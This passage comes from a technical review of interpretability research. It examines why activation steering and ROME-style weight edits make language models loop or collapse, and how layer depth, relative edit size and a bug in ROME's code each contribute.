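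Deng then reduced in steps what the last 15% of layers add to the stream, until they added nothing. At that point, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on negation had fallen only from 0.98 to 0.95. The errors were concentrated among the pairs with the largest dips. In the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11% of the answers changed, compared with none in the third with the smallest. On prompts about who did what to whom, 29.3% of the answers changed in the third with the largest dips and 3.4% in the third with the smallest.

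This is causal evidence that the last layers correct some answers, but most answers don't need them. Even in the largest Qwen2.5 model, the last layer whose prediction differed from the final answer was at 55–59% depth on average. The correction may also be less specific to late layers than Deng's account implies, because pruning the MLPs in the middle of the model also did more damage to the pairs with large dips than to the others. Lowering the precision of the weights did not, so these pairs aren't fragile to every kind of damage.

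In a further experiment, instruction-tuned versions of the Qwen and Llama models wrote longer, free-form answers, which a model from the other family judged. When the last 15% of layers added only 35% of their usual amount, accuracy stayed close to normal. Below 35%, it fell abruptly, to as low as 0.09. Deng doesn't report whether the failed answers looped, so the experiment shows only that free-form writing depends on the last layers but still works when their contribution is greatly reduced.

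### Self-repair

In Deng's experiments, late layers correct the model's own errors, whereas in self-repair they compensate for a change a researcher made earlier in the same pass through the model.

McDougall and colleagues measured self-repair in GPT-2 Small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the milk to", where the next word should be "John". Three heads do most of the work of copying "John" to the output. When the researchers disabled them, later heads changed their behaviour in two ways:

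- **Less suppression:** two copy-suppression heads had been lowering the logit of "John". With no strong prediction of "John" left to detect, they largely stopped.
- **Backup copying:** other heads, which had done little before, began to promote "John" themselves.

McDougall and colleagues compared each later head's contribution to John's lead over Mary before and after the change. The two copy-suppression heads accounted for 39% of the total compensation. One of them is in this model's final layer, so some of the compensation happens there.

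This experiment removed a signal, whereas steering adds one. The same heads might also counteract a vector that promotes a word already in the text. If so, this kind of repair would protect specifically against repetition, because the heads would have no earlier copy to attend to when the word first appears.

However, McDougall and colleagues also found that the part of the residual stream along a token's unembedding direction, which directly raises that token's logit, had little effect on self-repair. A steering vector could therefore make a word more likely without triggering the heads that would suppress it.

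### Resistance to steering in a 70-billion-parameter model

A model can also recover over several tokens by reacting to what it has just written. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* studies this in five Llama and Gemma models. The researchers asked 38 practical questions and steered each answer towards an unrelated sparse-autoencoder feature. For example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B how to calculate probability while steering it towards body positions. It began to describe standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability.

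The researchers set the steering strength separately for each feature so that first attempts scored an average of about 30 out of 100 from a judge model. Llama-3.3-70B explicitly restarted and improved on its first attempt in 3.8% of the steered answers. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. The researchers found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers.

Much of this recovery is a response to the off-topic text itself. When the researchers gave the off-topic opening to an unsteered copy of the model, it started again in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. In a matched comparison, the steered model started again in only 2–3% of cases, and about half of those restarts helped, so continued steering made the correction less successful.

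The researchers also tested whether recent on-topic text keeps the model on topic while steering continues. On a separate 100-point scale, continuations scored 8.7 with no on-topic text before them, 30.4 after on-topic text from an unsteered model and 54.5 after the model's own correction. So recent on-topic text explains about half of the improvement.

Recovery through the text doesn't require any layers after the edit, so in principle a model steered at its final layer could also process its own off-topic words and raise the logit of "Wait". But the same vector would act on that logit at the next step, and the restart would succeed only if "Wait" still had the highest logit.

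A model needs later layers to recover from an edit within a single pass. The researchers hypothesize that this is why edits at layer 33 gave better output than edits at layer 50, since the earlier edit leaves 47 layers to process the disturbance instead of 30. They didn't test this separately, and they chose the layer after seeing the results.

The features came from an autoencoder trained on layer 50, so at layer 33 the researchers were adding vectors from a different layer. This mismatch, rather than the extra layers after the edit, could explain the better output at layer 33, which makes the two edits harder to compare.

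The comparison between large and small models has a similar problem. The researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B at layer 19, which leaves only 13 layers after the edit, while the larger model had more than three times as many left. This fits the idea that remaining layers help a model recover, but the models also differ in size and training.

Having layers left after the edit doesn't guarantee recovery. At higher edit strengths, the output of Llama-3.3-70B degraded into repetition even with 47 layers after the edit and a repetition penalty of 1.1. Xie's "Since Since Since" output also came from a model with five layers left after the edit.

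### Predictions for three depths

The table applies the two explanations to Srivastav's 24-layer Qwen model, on the assumption that the edits are equally strong at each depth.

| Layer steered | Layers left | If disruption causes loops | If lack of repair causes loops | Srivastav's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 (about 80% depth) | 5 | Most harm, because five layers receive altered input | Least harm | Fluent |
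| 23 (penultimate) | 1 | Some harm, through the last layer | More harm | Fluent |
| 24 (final) | 0 | No harm beyond the push itself | Most harm | Loops at higher strengths |

If altered input to the late layers caused loops, steering at layers 19 and 23 should cause more looping than steering at layer 24, but it doesn't. Although the late layers do important work, the evidence suggests that steering them moderately doesn't disrupt that work enough to make this model loop. Disruption remains a plausible cause of loops after a weight edit, which changes how the edited layer itself works.

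Lack of repair correctly predicts which layer is worst to edit, but it doesn't by itself explain why the harm rises so sharply. If each layer repaired a little, the harm should rise gradually towards the end, and editing layer 23 should already cause some trouble. The explanation works only if layer 24 does most of the repair alone. A copy-suppression head in that layer could do this. Such a head repairs edits in GPT-2 Small, but nobody has shown that Qwen 3.5-2B has one.

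Srivastav's sweep doesn't cleanly test either explanation, because it used a different vector at each layer and the vectors may have differed in length relative to the stream. A better test would add the layer-23 vector, unchanged, after layer 24. By the equation above, the two edits would then differ only by r, the last layer's response. If the model loops only under the later edit, the last layer's response prevents the loop. If it stays fluent under both, the loops Srivastav observed came from some property of the layer-24 vector.

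Sinii and colleagues made almost this comparison when they moved their trained vector for mathematics from before Qwen's last layer to after it and lost much of the gain. The last layer had helped by building on the vector, not by cancelling it. But they measured accuracy, not repetition, and training had already selected a vector that didn't ruin the text, so we can't tell from this result whether the last layer would stop a loop.

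Researchers could look for the repair directly by checking whether r lowers the logit of the token that v promotes, especially once that token has appeared in the text. They could then steer at layer 23 while disabling the heads in layer 24 one at a time. If the model began to loop only when they disabled a copy-suppression head, that would show that the repair exists and that this head is responsible for it.

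## Is the cause the depth of the edit or its size?

Srivastav's steering vectors for layers 23 and 24 may differ in length, and so may the residual stream's vectors at those layers. The same α can therefore produce a larger edit, relative to the stream, at one layer than at the other. If the edits at layer 24 were relatively larger, the loops there may have little to do with the layer's depth.

### How fast the stream lengthens

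The residual stream usually gets longer from layer to layer. If a layer adds a vector a at right angles to the stream h, the new length is √(‖h‖² + ‖a‖²). For example, a stream of length 50 grows to about 71 when a layer adds a perpendicular vector of length 50. A layer can also shorten the stream by adding a vector that points against it.

*Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the residual stream is about 75 long at layer 22 and about 188 long at layer 24. The layers in between must have added a vector at least 113 long, which is longer than the stream they received. This agrees with Lad and colleagues' finding that the MLPs in the last tenth of a model add longer vectors.

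Khan and colleagues didn't go beyond layer 24, so these numbers don't show whether the final layer lengthens the stream further or shortens it. A vector of fixed length would be smaller relative to the stream in the first case and larger in the second.

The stream's length also varies greatly between models. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, reports an average length of about 900 at layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. A vector of length 20 is 2% as long as the stream there, compared with 27% at layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B.

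### Growth should make late layers harder to steer

Suppose the residual stream has length 50 at an early layer and 200 at the end. A vector of length 20 is 40% as long as the early stream but only 10% as long as the final one. Later layers add to the stream, so the vector stays in the sum, and its direct share of the final stream is about 10% wherever researchers add it. Adding it early also changes the input to all the layers in between. A vector of fixed length should therefore have the least effect at late layers, whether it steers the model or disrupts its output.

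Khan and colleagues measured how strongly a sparse-autoencoder feature must be steered to change a model's behaviour. They steered with one feature at a time, at eight strengths from 0.25 to 20, while the model answered 100 prompts on safety-relevant topics. A feature passed if at least one of these strengths raised the share of refusals by ten percentage points.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Features that never passed | Average strength needed by the rest |
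|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20 | 77% | 12 of 100 | 3.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 22 | 85% | 27 of 100 | 3.84 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 24 | 92% | Output collapsed | None given |
| Gemma-2-9B | 20 | 48% | 2 of 75 | 4.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36 | 86% | 46 of 100 | 4.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 47% | 0 of 300 | 6.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 72% | 0 of 300 | 6.71 |

The results fit the expectation except at layer 24 of the small Gemma model. The strength needed rises with depth in all three models, and more features fail at deeper layers in both Gemma models. At layer 36 of the 9B model, slightly under half of the features fail, although the paper's text calls them a majority. A strength of −20 on those features still lowered the refusal rate substantially.

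Some edits may have failed to make the model refuse because they were too disruptive, not too weak. Khan and colleagues discarded replies of fewer than five tokens, replies that repeated one token more than 15 times in a row, and replies that the unsteered model found very improbable. A repeated phrase can pass all three checks, because no token repeats back to back and the model assigns high probability to each new copy. The refusal score is based on phrases such as "I cannot", so a loop of other words counts as a failure to refuse. At strength 20, this score agreed with an independent judge on only half of a sample of replies.

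### Why did layer 24 of the small Gemma model collapse?

Khan and colleagues attribute the collapse to the longer stream, which they say made the same strengths apply about 2.5 times more force. That explanation fails if relative edit size is what matters. Their paper also describes the edit in two incompatible ways:

- **The formula** adds α times the feature's vector, without scaling. If the vector has length one, the strongest edit is 27% of the stream at layer 22 and 11% at layer 24, so the edits were relatively smaller where the model collapsed.
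- **The discussion of depth** says that the stream's length scales the edit. The vector at layer 24 is then 2.5 times longer, but so is the stream, and the relative size is the same at both layers.

The second description is probably closer to what they ran. Xie used a strength of 200 at layer 20 of a Gemma-2-2B model, and the model kept some of its accuracy, so an unscaled strength of 3 should have had little effect. But under either description, the edits at layer 24 were no larger relative to the stream than those at layer 22.

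The cause could be the depth itself or the features, which differ between layers because each layer has its own autoencoder. Some features must be pushed harder than others. At layer 20 of the 9B model, features with more similar neighbours tended to need less strength (a rank correlation of −0.55). Khan and colleagues suggest that pushing along one feature also pushes along its neighbours, which often promote refusal too. Two layers can therefore respond differently to edits of the same relative size because the edits use different features.

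### The steering vector can lengthen too

Srivastav's α sets the size of the edit as a multiple of the language gap, which differs at every layer. If the gap grows faster with depth than the length of the residual stream does, the same α produces a relatively larger edit in late layers. The table compares three ways of setting the vector's length, using invented stream lengths of 50 and 200.

| Length of the added vector | Relative size at the earlier layer (stream 50) | Relative size at the later layer (stream 200) |
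|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Two gaps, if the gap widens from 10 to 80 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 times the stream's length | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The choice of units can therefore make late layers appear robust or fragile, which may explain part of the disagreement between earlier studies. In *CLaS-Bench*, a given α produced an edit of the same length at every layer, and Suri and colleagues used the same range of strengths at every layer. Both found deeper edits less damaging, whereas Srivastav, who measured strength in gaps, found the last layer fragile. The three studies also used different models and tasks, so the pattern is only suggestive.

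A plausible reason for the language gap to widen at the end of a model is that the final stream has to produce the next-token scores, and English and Chinese texts need almost entirely different next tokens. A state about to produce an English word may therefore lie far from one about to produce a Chinese word.

If the size of the edit explains the loops, the same α must give a much larger ratio at layer 24 than the 0.1 to 0.4 of Srivastav's moderate edits in layers 17 to 23. It might, since half a gap at layer 24 switched the language as fully as three gaps at layer 17. But late edits also act more directly on the next token, so a short vector could have the same effect. Researchers could distinguish these two explanations by dividing the gap at each layer by the length of the stream there.

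### A large enough edit hides the context at any depth

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove that a strong enough push overrides the context wherever researchers add it. After an edit at layer l, the final stream is

h′(L) = h(l) + αv + R

Here R is everything that the later layers add. The proof has three steps:

1. Each layer normalises the stream before its attention and MLP read it. However large α becomes, their input stays limited in size, and so does their output. R therefore can't grow without limit.
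2. The term αv does grow without limit, so it eventually outweighs both h(l) and R.
3. The final normalisation discards the stream's length, and the logits approach Norm(v) · W_U.

This result doesn't depend on the context or the layer number. Adding the same vector at layer 5 or after the last layer leads to the same logits, so a large enough vector can cause the same one-token loop at either depth.

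The context starts to lose influence long before this limit, because the normalisation at each later layer's input shrinks the original stream just as the final normalisation does. If the same vector dominates at every position, the next layer's input is nearly identical everywhere. Attention then averages nearly identical values, whichever positions it weights most, and the MLP computes nearly the same output at each position, so what the later layers add becomes almost constant too. These additions also have less effect, because the vector has greatly increased the stream's norm.

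The proof depends on several conditions:

- **Normalised inputs.** If layers read the raw stream, their outputs could grow along with α, and R might never become negligible.
- **A vector at every position.** For a single prediction, it's enough to edit the last position. To keep a model repeating itself, researchers must also edit each new token. If they edit only the prompt, the generated tokens have unedited streams, and the model can still respond to its own text.
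- **A vector that survives normalisation.** LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries, so it would erase a vector whose entries were all equal.

The proof also covers only the limit of very large α, not the value of α at which repetition starts. Depth can still affect that threshold, because it determines the lengths of the residual stream and the added vector, and how many later layers there are for the edit to disrupt or to repair the edit. No layers follow the final one, so it would have the highest threshold if only disruption mattered and the lowest if only repair did.

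### What happens on the way to the limit

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also worked out how probabilities change at ordinary strengths, using a much simpler model than a transformer. It assigns one vector to each context and multiplies it by an output matrix, with no normalisation and no later layers. Each token z has a score M(z), which measures how much likelier the token is in contexts that express the target concept than in contexts that don't. Steering changes the token's probability p(z) to

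p′(z) = p(z) · e^(αM(z)) / S

where S is the sum of p · e^(αM) over all tokens. The next table works through an invented vocabulary of three words, steered towards joy.

| α | "the" (M = 0) | "happy" (M = 2) | "joy" (M = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.94 |

The probability of "happy" rises and then falls, even though the word fits the target. Only the token with the highest M keeps gaining probability. At α = 2 the model can still produce either of two joyful words, but by α = 5 it almost always produces the same one. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show that most tokens follow the same rise and fall, and that unrelated tokens peak at lower strengths than related ones. This leaves a range of strengths in which the concept is present and the output hasn't yet narrowed to a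 few tokens.

They checked these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer GPT to Qwen3-8B. For each of twelve concepts, they subtracted the average activation on ordinary text from the average on text that expresses the concept. At α = 200, the most probable tokens for joy included "happiness", "joyful" and "laughter". Edits at middle and late layers usually promoted words related to the concept. Edits at early layers more often promoted unrelated tokens, presumably because many later layers transformed the push before it reached the output.

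The results at the final layer came closest to the simple theory. Steering there made tokens with extreme values of M dominate, which generally didn't happen at intermediate layers. This fits the account that steering at the final layer adds a fixed bias to the logits.

Their best evidence for collapse at any depth comes from cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts real text. They steered at early, middle and late layers and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text. When the steering strength α was near 0, the added error grew with the square of α, so doubling a weak edit roughly quadrupled the added error. At large strengths the error levelled off, as it should if the predictions no longer depend on the text.

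According to the theory, any steering worsens cross-entropy. This follows from the assumption that the unsteered model already predicts its training data perfectly. Steering can still improve performance on some tasks, as when Sinii and colleagues used a constant vector to improve a model's mathematics.

These experiments don't measure loops directly. Cross-entropy measures how well the model predicts existing text. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues did generate text, the judge only had to find a word related to the concept, even if the sentence made no sense. They do mention that at some layers and strengths, a hyphen or full stop became the most probable token and the output degenerated. The sweeps also don't show which depth has the lowest threshold, because α multiplies a different vector at each layer.

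### Repetition away from the final layer

In their summarisation study, Braun and colleagues observed repetition directly in thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They asked for summaries of chats, news articles and scientific papers, and steered each model at middle-to-late layers with strengths between −5 and 5. A strength of 1 adds the average difference in activations between two contrasting sets of texts, such as positive and negative ones.

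In all thirteen models, quality fell substantially at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. The models first invented facts that suited the target, such as happy events that were not in the source article. At higher strengths, they repeated words closely associated with the steering direction. The limit Norm(v) · W_U predicts such words if the vector represents the concept well.

In Llama 8B, steering towards toxicity degraded the text at strengths above 1 and often ended in loops of toxic words, while steering sentiment did less damage, which began at higher strengths. Braun and colleagues attribute the difference to the model's safety training, which the toxicity vector has to override. The difference could also arise if the toxicity vector is longer than the sentiment vector, because the same strength would then produce a larger edit.

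Larger models tolerated stronger steering, and Braun and colleagues suggest that the extra layers in these models absorb the edit. Here too, the edit's relative size could be the cause, because a strength of 2 may be a smaller share of the residual stream in a larger model. The study shows that repetition collapse is common at layers other than the last. The researchers chose the layers by rule of thumb and didn't compare depths, so the study can't show where models are most fragile.

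### Scaling the edit to the stream

Researchers can remove the effect of the stream's growth by making the vector proportional to it. Vitenko's version is

h′ = h + α‖h‖N

where N is a direction of length one. The strength α is then exactly the relative edit size ρ, at every layer and in every model. A simpler version uses the layer's average length, measured once on sample prompts, which makes ρ correct on average but not for each token.

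Vitenko used this formula to shorten the reasoning of Qwen3 models, which often recheck answers that are already right. The direction N steers the model towards continuing its solution instead of rechecking it. In Qwen3-1.7B, Vitenko applied it at layer 20 with α = 1, so the added vector was as long as the stream. On the GSM8K arithmetic problems, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points from 90.3%.

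This edit didn't ruin the model, although its relative size was well above Srivastav's fluent range of 0.1 to 0.4. The most likely reason is that Vitenko steered only at paragraph breaks after the first 256 tokens. Random vectors of the same length, added at the same points, changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The edits left in the cache also had little effect. When Vitenko reran 789 steered answers with and without the intervention, the probabilities of 99.1% of the later tokens changed by less than a fifth. Adding a constant vector of the same relative size at every token could be far more harmful.

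Even sparse edits could be too strong. Vitenko steered the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model at layer 67 of 94, about 71% of the way through. At α = 2, 39% of its attempts at competition problems ran until they reached the token limit, which Vitenko attributes to loops. The paper gives no repetition rates, so some of those attempts may have been long without being repetitive. On the same problems, the 1.7-billion-parameter model instead switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at α = 1.

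The usable strength also varied between models. Vitenko tuned α separately for four Qwen3 models, all steered at 71–72% depth, and chose 1 for the smallest, 0.75 for the next two and 1.5 for the largest. Vitenko chose these values to balance shorter answers against accuracy, so they don't show where each model collapses. But they suggest that a strength that works in one model may be wrong for another, even at the same relative depth and relative edit size.

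### What a fair comparison across depths must hold fixed

Matching the relative edit size removes the most obvious difference between layers, but ρ does not measure the angle between the vector and the stream. If the two have the same length, so that ρ = 1, adding a perpendicular vector turns the stream by 45 degrees. A vector that points partly along the stream, with a cosine of 0.5, turns it by 30 degrees, and one with a cosine of −0.5 turns it by 60. If the vector points exactly along the stream, the edit only doubles the stream's length, and the next normalisation undoes that. Researchers should therefore report the angle as well as ρ.

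Average lengths can also mislead. Khan and colleagues note that attention sinks, positions that attract a large share of attention regardless of their content, have unusually long streams. Including them in an average overstates the length of a typical stream, which makes an edit look relatively smaller than it is.

The vector's direction is a harder problem, because a direction that represents Chinese at layer 12 may represent something else at layer 24. Researchers can avoid this by giving each layer its own vector, which keeps the meaning roughly constant, but the effect per unit of length can then vary. They could therefore compare layers twice, once at equal relative size and once at strengths that produce the same change in behaviour. Testing random vectors of equal relative size would show how much of the damage depends on direction. In a test of single edits, Vitenko saw signs that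 size alone can have an effect, as even the control edits suppressed the model's doubts at larger strengths.

The timing of the edit, the sampling settings and the length of the output should also be the same at every layer. Researchers could then raise the strength of the edit at each layer of Srivastav's Qwen model until the model began to loop, and record ρ and the angle at that point. If the model began to loop at about the same values for layers 23 and 24, the size of the edit would explain the difference between the two layers. If it looped at much smaller values for layer 24, and did so for several directions, the layer's position would matter apart from the size of the edit.

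## Why do weight edits cause repetition, and which layers do editors choose?

Weight editing is another way to test whether late layers cause repetition. Editors mostly change the early and middle layers, yet a single edit there can make a model keep repeating one word. Most of the known cases involve ROME, which rewrites one matrix in one layer.

### The MLP as a store of keys and values

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat the MLP matrix W_out as a memory that maps keys to values. The key is the set of neuron activations that enters the matrix, and the value is the vector that comes out. At the last token of "Space Needle", for example, the key identifies the landmark, and the value carries what this layer adds about it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) explains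 that any linear transformation can serve as such a memory, so the method also applies to models that aren't transformers.

To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, an editor takes three steps:

1. **Find the key.** Run the model on the name several times, each time after different random text, and average the activations at the name's last token. Call the average k.
2. **Find the value.** Use gradient descent to search for an output v* at that token that makes the model answer "Paris".
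3. **Insert the pair.** Change W_out so that k produces v*, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

ΔW = q(v* − k·W_out) / (k·q), where q = C⁻¹k

Here k·W_out is the old output for the subject, and the matrix C records how the activations vary over a large sample of text. The numerator is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a rank-one matrix.

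The formula also gives the extra vector that any other context, with activations n, receives:

n·ΔW = s(v* − k·W_out), where s = (n·q) / (k·q)

The factor s is the share of the edit that the context receives. It equals 1 for the subject and should be close to 0 for unrelated text. If k·q is 10 and n·q is 0.2 for a sentence about cooking, that sentence receives 2% of the edit. The extra vector always points in the same direction, so ROME works like steering with one vector whose strength depends on how closely the context matches the subject.

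MEMIT can insert thousands of facts at once. For a single fact, it differs from ROME only in spreading the update over several layers, as Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*

### A single edit can break a model

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for single edits that ruin a model. They edited GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama2-7b with four methods, starting each edit from the original model, and measured perplexity on 50 ordinary sentences. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse.

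ROME caused collapses in all three models on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements to insert. 77 edits broke GPT-2 XL, 85 broke GPT-J and 21 broke Llama2-7b, fewer than 4 in 1,000 each. Yang and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers missed these collapses because they relied on averages or on samples of the data.

In the worst case for Llama2-7b, an edit raised perplexity from 37.25 to 7,751. Accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 68% to 0.08%. A randomly chosen stable edit left perplexity unchanged. The worst edit changed the weights in the edited layer (layer 5 counting from 0, or the sixth of 32) far more than the stable edit did.

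We can't tell from high perplexity whether a model repeats itself. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) looked at the generated text. They call an edit that suddenly ruins a model a "disabling edit", and in their typical example the model constantly repeats a single word. To find more cases, they made thousands of single edits to GPT-J and measured the length of ΔW and the entropy of the words in the generated text. The edits formed two clusters, one with much larger weight changes.

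Some collapsed models produce varied text instead. Yang and colleagues inserted the claim that Microsoft makes Motion, an Apple product, into GPT-2 XL. Perplexity rose to 6,275, and accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense, fell to 55%, close to guessing. The n-gram entropy score, which detects loops, would have missed most of this damage because it was still 612, compared with 643 after a harmless edit.

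### Why the update becomes so large

Two groups independently traced the collapses to a mismatch in ROME's code: Gupta and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, who followed up their first study in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024). The published formula uses the averaged key k throughout. The code used k in some places but in others used k₀, the key for the bare prompt with no random text in front:

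ΔW = q(v* − k₀·W_out) / (k₀·q), where q = C⁻¹k

When k and k₀ are similar, this makes little difference. When they differ, k₀·q can be close to zero, and dividing by it makes the update huge. Yang and colleagues compared the average size of the denominator and the numerator in edits that broke a model and edits that didn't:

| Model | Denominator, normal edits | Denominator, collapses | Numerator, normal edits | Numerator, collapses |
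|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 9.60 | 0.04 | 79.91 | 168.55 |
| GPT-J | 12.78 | 0.04 | 88.69 | 140.27 |
| Llama2-7b | 2.63 | 0.01 | 16.52 | 4.57 |

Dividing these averages suggests that the update in the collapses is about 500 times as large in GPT-2 XL and very roughly 70 times as large in Llama2-7b. In Llama2-7b the numerator is also smaller in the collapses, so the increase comes entirely from the smaller denominator.

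The mismatch also explains why such an edit can look successful. By the formula, the bare prompt still produces exactly v*, however small the denominator is, so the model gives the new answer. The edit causes problems when the same name comes later in a text, because its key there is close to k. If k·q in a GPT-2 XL collapse is about as large as in a normal edit, the later name receives 9.60/0.04 = 240 times the intended change. The sentence about cooking, whose n·q is 0.2, receives five times the change meant for the subject.

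### The first token is unusual

In nearly all the GPT-2 XL and GPT-J collapses, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt, as in "Minecraft, created by Microsoft". Such a token can attend only to itself. Yang and colleagues found that the keys of first tokens lie far from those of later tokens, even in prompts that don't lead to collapse. Putting random text in front of the subject moves it to a later position, where its key looks normal. For these subjects, k₀ is therefore a first-token key, while k is an average of ordinary keys from later positions.

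Llama2-7b, Mistral-7b and Llama3-8b avoid this because their tokenisers put a special token at the start of every input, so the subject never comes first. When the researchers removed that token, these models collapsed as well. The position embedding, which encodes a token's place in the input, isn't the whole explanation, because giving the first token the second token's position embedding didn't fully prevent collapse.

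In the 21 Llama2-7b collapses, the subjects instead end in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr.". Yang and colleagues did not explain this pattern, but using the same key throughout prevented these collapses too.

That fix kept perplexity close to normal in all three models. In GPT-2 XL, the highest perplexity after any of the problem edits fell from 26,085 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model. But only 5% of those edits now succeeded, because the update is scaled for k and the bare prompt receives only about 0.04/9.60, or 0.4%, of the change. When the researchers also put random text in front of the test prompts, all of these edits succeeded.

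### From a huge update to a repeated word

Neither group traced how the oversized matrix leads to the repeated word, but the rank-one form suggests an explanation. The edited MLP adds a multiple of a single vector at every position, including each newly generated token. When the denominator is tiny, that multiple is large at almost every position. This resembles constant steering at a very high strength, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved hides the context at any depth.

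A weight edit does not act exactly like constant steering, because s varies with the context and can be negative. When s is negative, the vector pushes the other way and promotes different tokens. An edited model could then switch between several words or write varied nonsense, which may be why the broken GPT-2 XL still had fairly high n-gram entropy. As with a steering vector, researchers could test this account by comparing the tokens that v* − k·W_out promotes most with the words the broken model repeats.

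ROME usually edits layers well before the end of the model. In GPT-J, the default is the sixth of 28 layers, and in GPT-2 XL, editors commonly use a layer near the 18th of 48. Weight edits can therefore cause repetition even when they are not in the late layers. In these cases, an error in the size and targeting of the update caused the collapse.

### Collapse after many edits

An editor may want to correct many facts in the same model, one after another. In their first study, Yang and colleagues tested this with 107 "hard" facts, each of which had broken at least one model when edited alone, and 107 normal ones. They compared ROME and MEMIT with fine-tuning and with MEND, which trains a second network to predict the weight changes. The table gives the perplexity of Llama2-7b after all the edits.

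| Method | 107 normal facts | 107 hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 2,170 | 2,120 |
| MEND | 44,600 | 40,700 |
| ROME | 37.5 | 119 billion |
| MEMIT | 99.8 | 68,500 |

Fine-tuning and MEND made the model collapse with either set of facts. ROME and MEMIT did so only with the hard facts. MEMIT spreads each edit over several layers, but that didn't prevent collapse. Across the three models, most collapses on hard facts came within 60 edits. MEMIT left GPT-2 XL intact, with a perplexity of 73, but only 23 of its 107 edits succeeded.

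Few facts disable the model when edited, but a long series of edits will almost certainly include one. If 85 of 21,919 facts disable GPT-J, a random sequence has a 50% chance of including one within about 180 edits, and a sequence of 5,000 should include about 19. Gupta and colleagues did find that every long sequence of edits made with the original code ended in a sudden collapse, each at a different point.

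The corrected code, called r-ROME, uses k throughout. After 5,000 edits in a row, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 98% of the edited facts, compared with 62% under the original code. The updates were also orders of magnitude smaller, and performance on other language tasks declined gradually instead of collapsing.

The correction limits the damage but doesn't remove it. r-ROME scored 81% on leaving related facts unchanged when Gupta and colleagues made each edit to a fresh copy of GPT-J, but 60% after 5,000 edits to the same copy. The updates also kept growing over the sequence. This growth is more likely to come from the other factor, v* − k·W_out, than from small denominators, because the edited layer computes its keys before W_out, so earlier edits don't change them. As the layer drifts from its original state, the search for v* may need a larger change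 to produce each new answer.

### How causal tracing pointed to the middle

Editors chose early and middle layers largely because of causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used to find where a model recalls a fact. The project page for *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* describes the idea as corrupting a computation and then restoring parts of it to see which ones bring the answer back. In an example from Hase and colleagues, the prompt is "The Space Needle is in the city of":

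1. Run the model normally. It gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token replace the MLP outputs of a few neighbouring layers with those from the normal run.

The tracing effect is the rise in probability from the second run to the third. If restoring the states around layer 6 raises the probability to 0.5, those states carry much of the information about Seattle. On average, MLPs in the early to middle layers had the largest effects at the last token of the subject.

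Meng and colleagues then edited at different layers and tokens to confirm this. ROME worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, and edits at layer 18 carried over best to reworded prompts. They also report that editing late attention modules "leads to regurgitation". In context, this probably means that the model recites the inserted answer without applying it to other wordings, rather than that it loops. The finding also concerns attention weights, which ROME doesn't edit, so it doesn't clearly support avoiding late layers to prevent loops.

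### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

Tracing and editing results can agree on average over many facts even if tracing doesn't show where to edit any particular fact, so Hase and colleagues tested individual facts. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one with ROME at several layers, from the first to the last. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the usual range of layers 4 to 9, for example in layers 16 to 20. If tracing were a good guide to where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where the tracing effect is strong.

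They found no such relationship. At layer 6, facts with larger tracing effects were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was near zero. In a regression, the layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

Hase and colleagues tried four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, in case inserting a false fact was the wrong task for the comparison. They also tried MEMIT and two versions of fine-tuning. Across these combinations, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variation. That maximum came from a task designed to mimic tracing, in which the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject's embeddings.

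Much of the 94.7% that the layer explains probably comes from ROME's failure at the last tested layer. At every other tested layer, its average rewrite score, which measures how far the edit raises the new answer's probability towards 1, was above 96%. With scores so close to the maximum, tracing also had little variation left to explain. But the researchers repeated the analysis with reworded prompts, where the scores had more room to vary, and tracing still added less than 3%.

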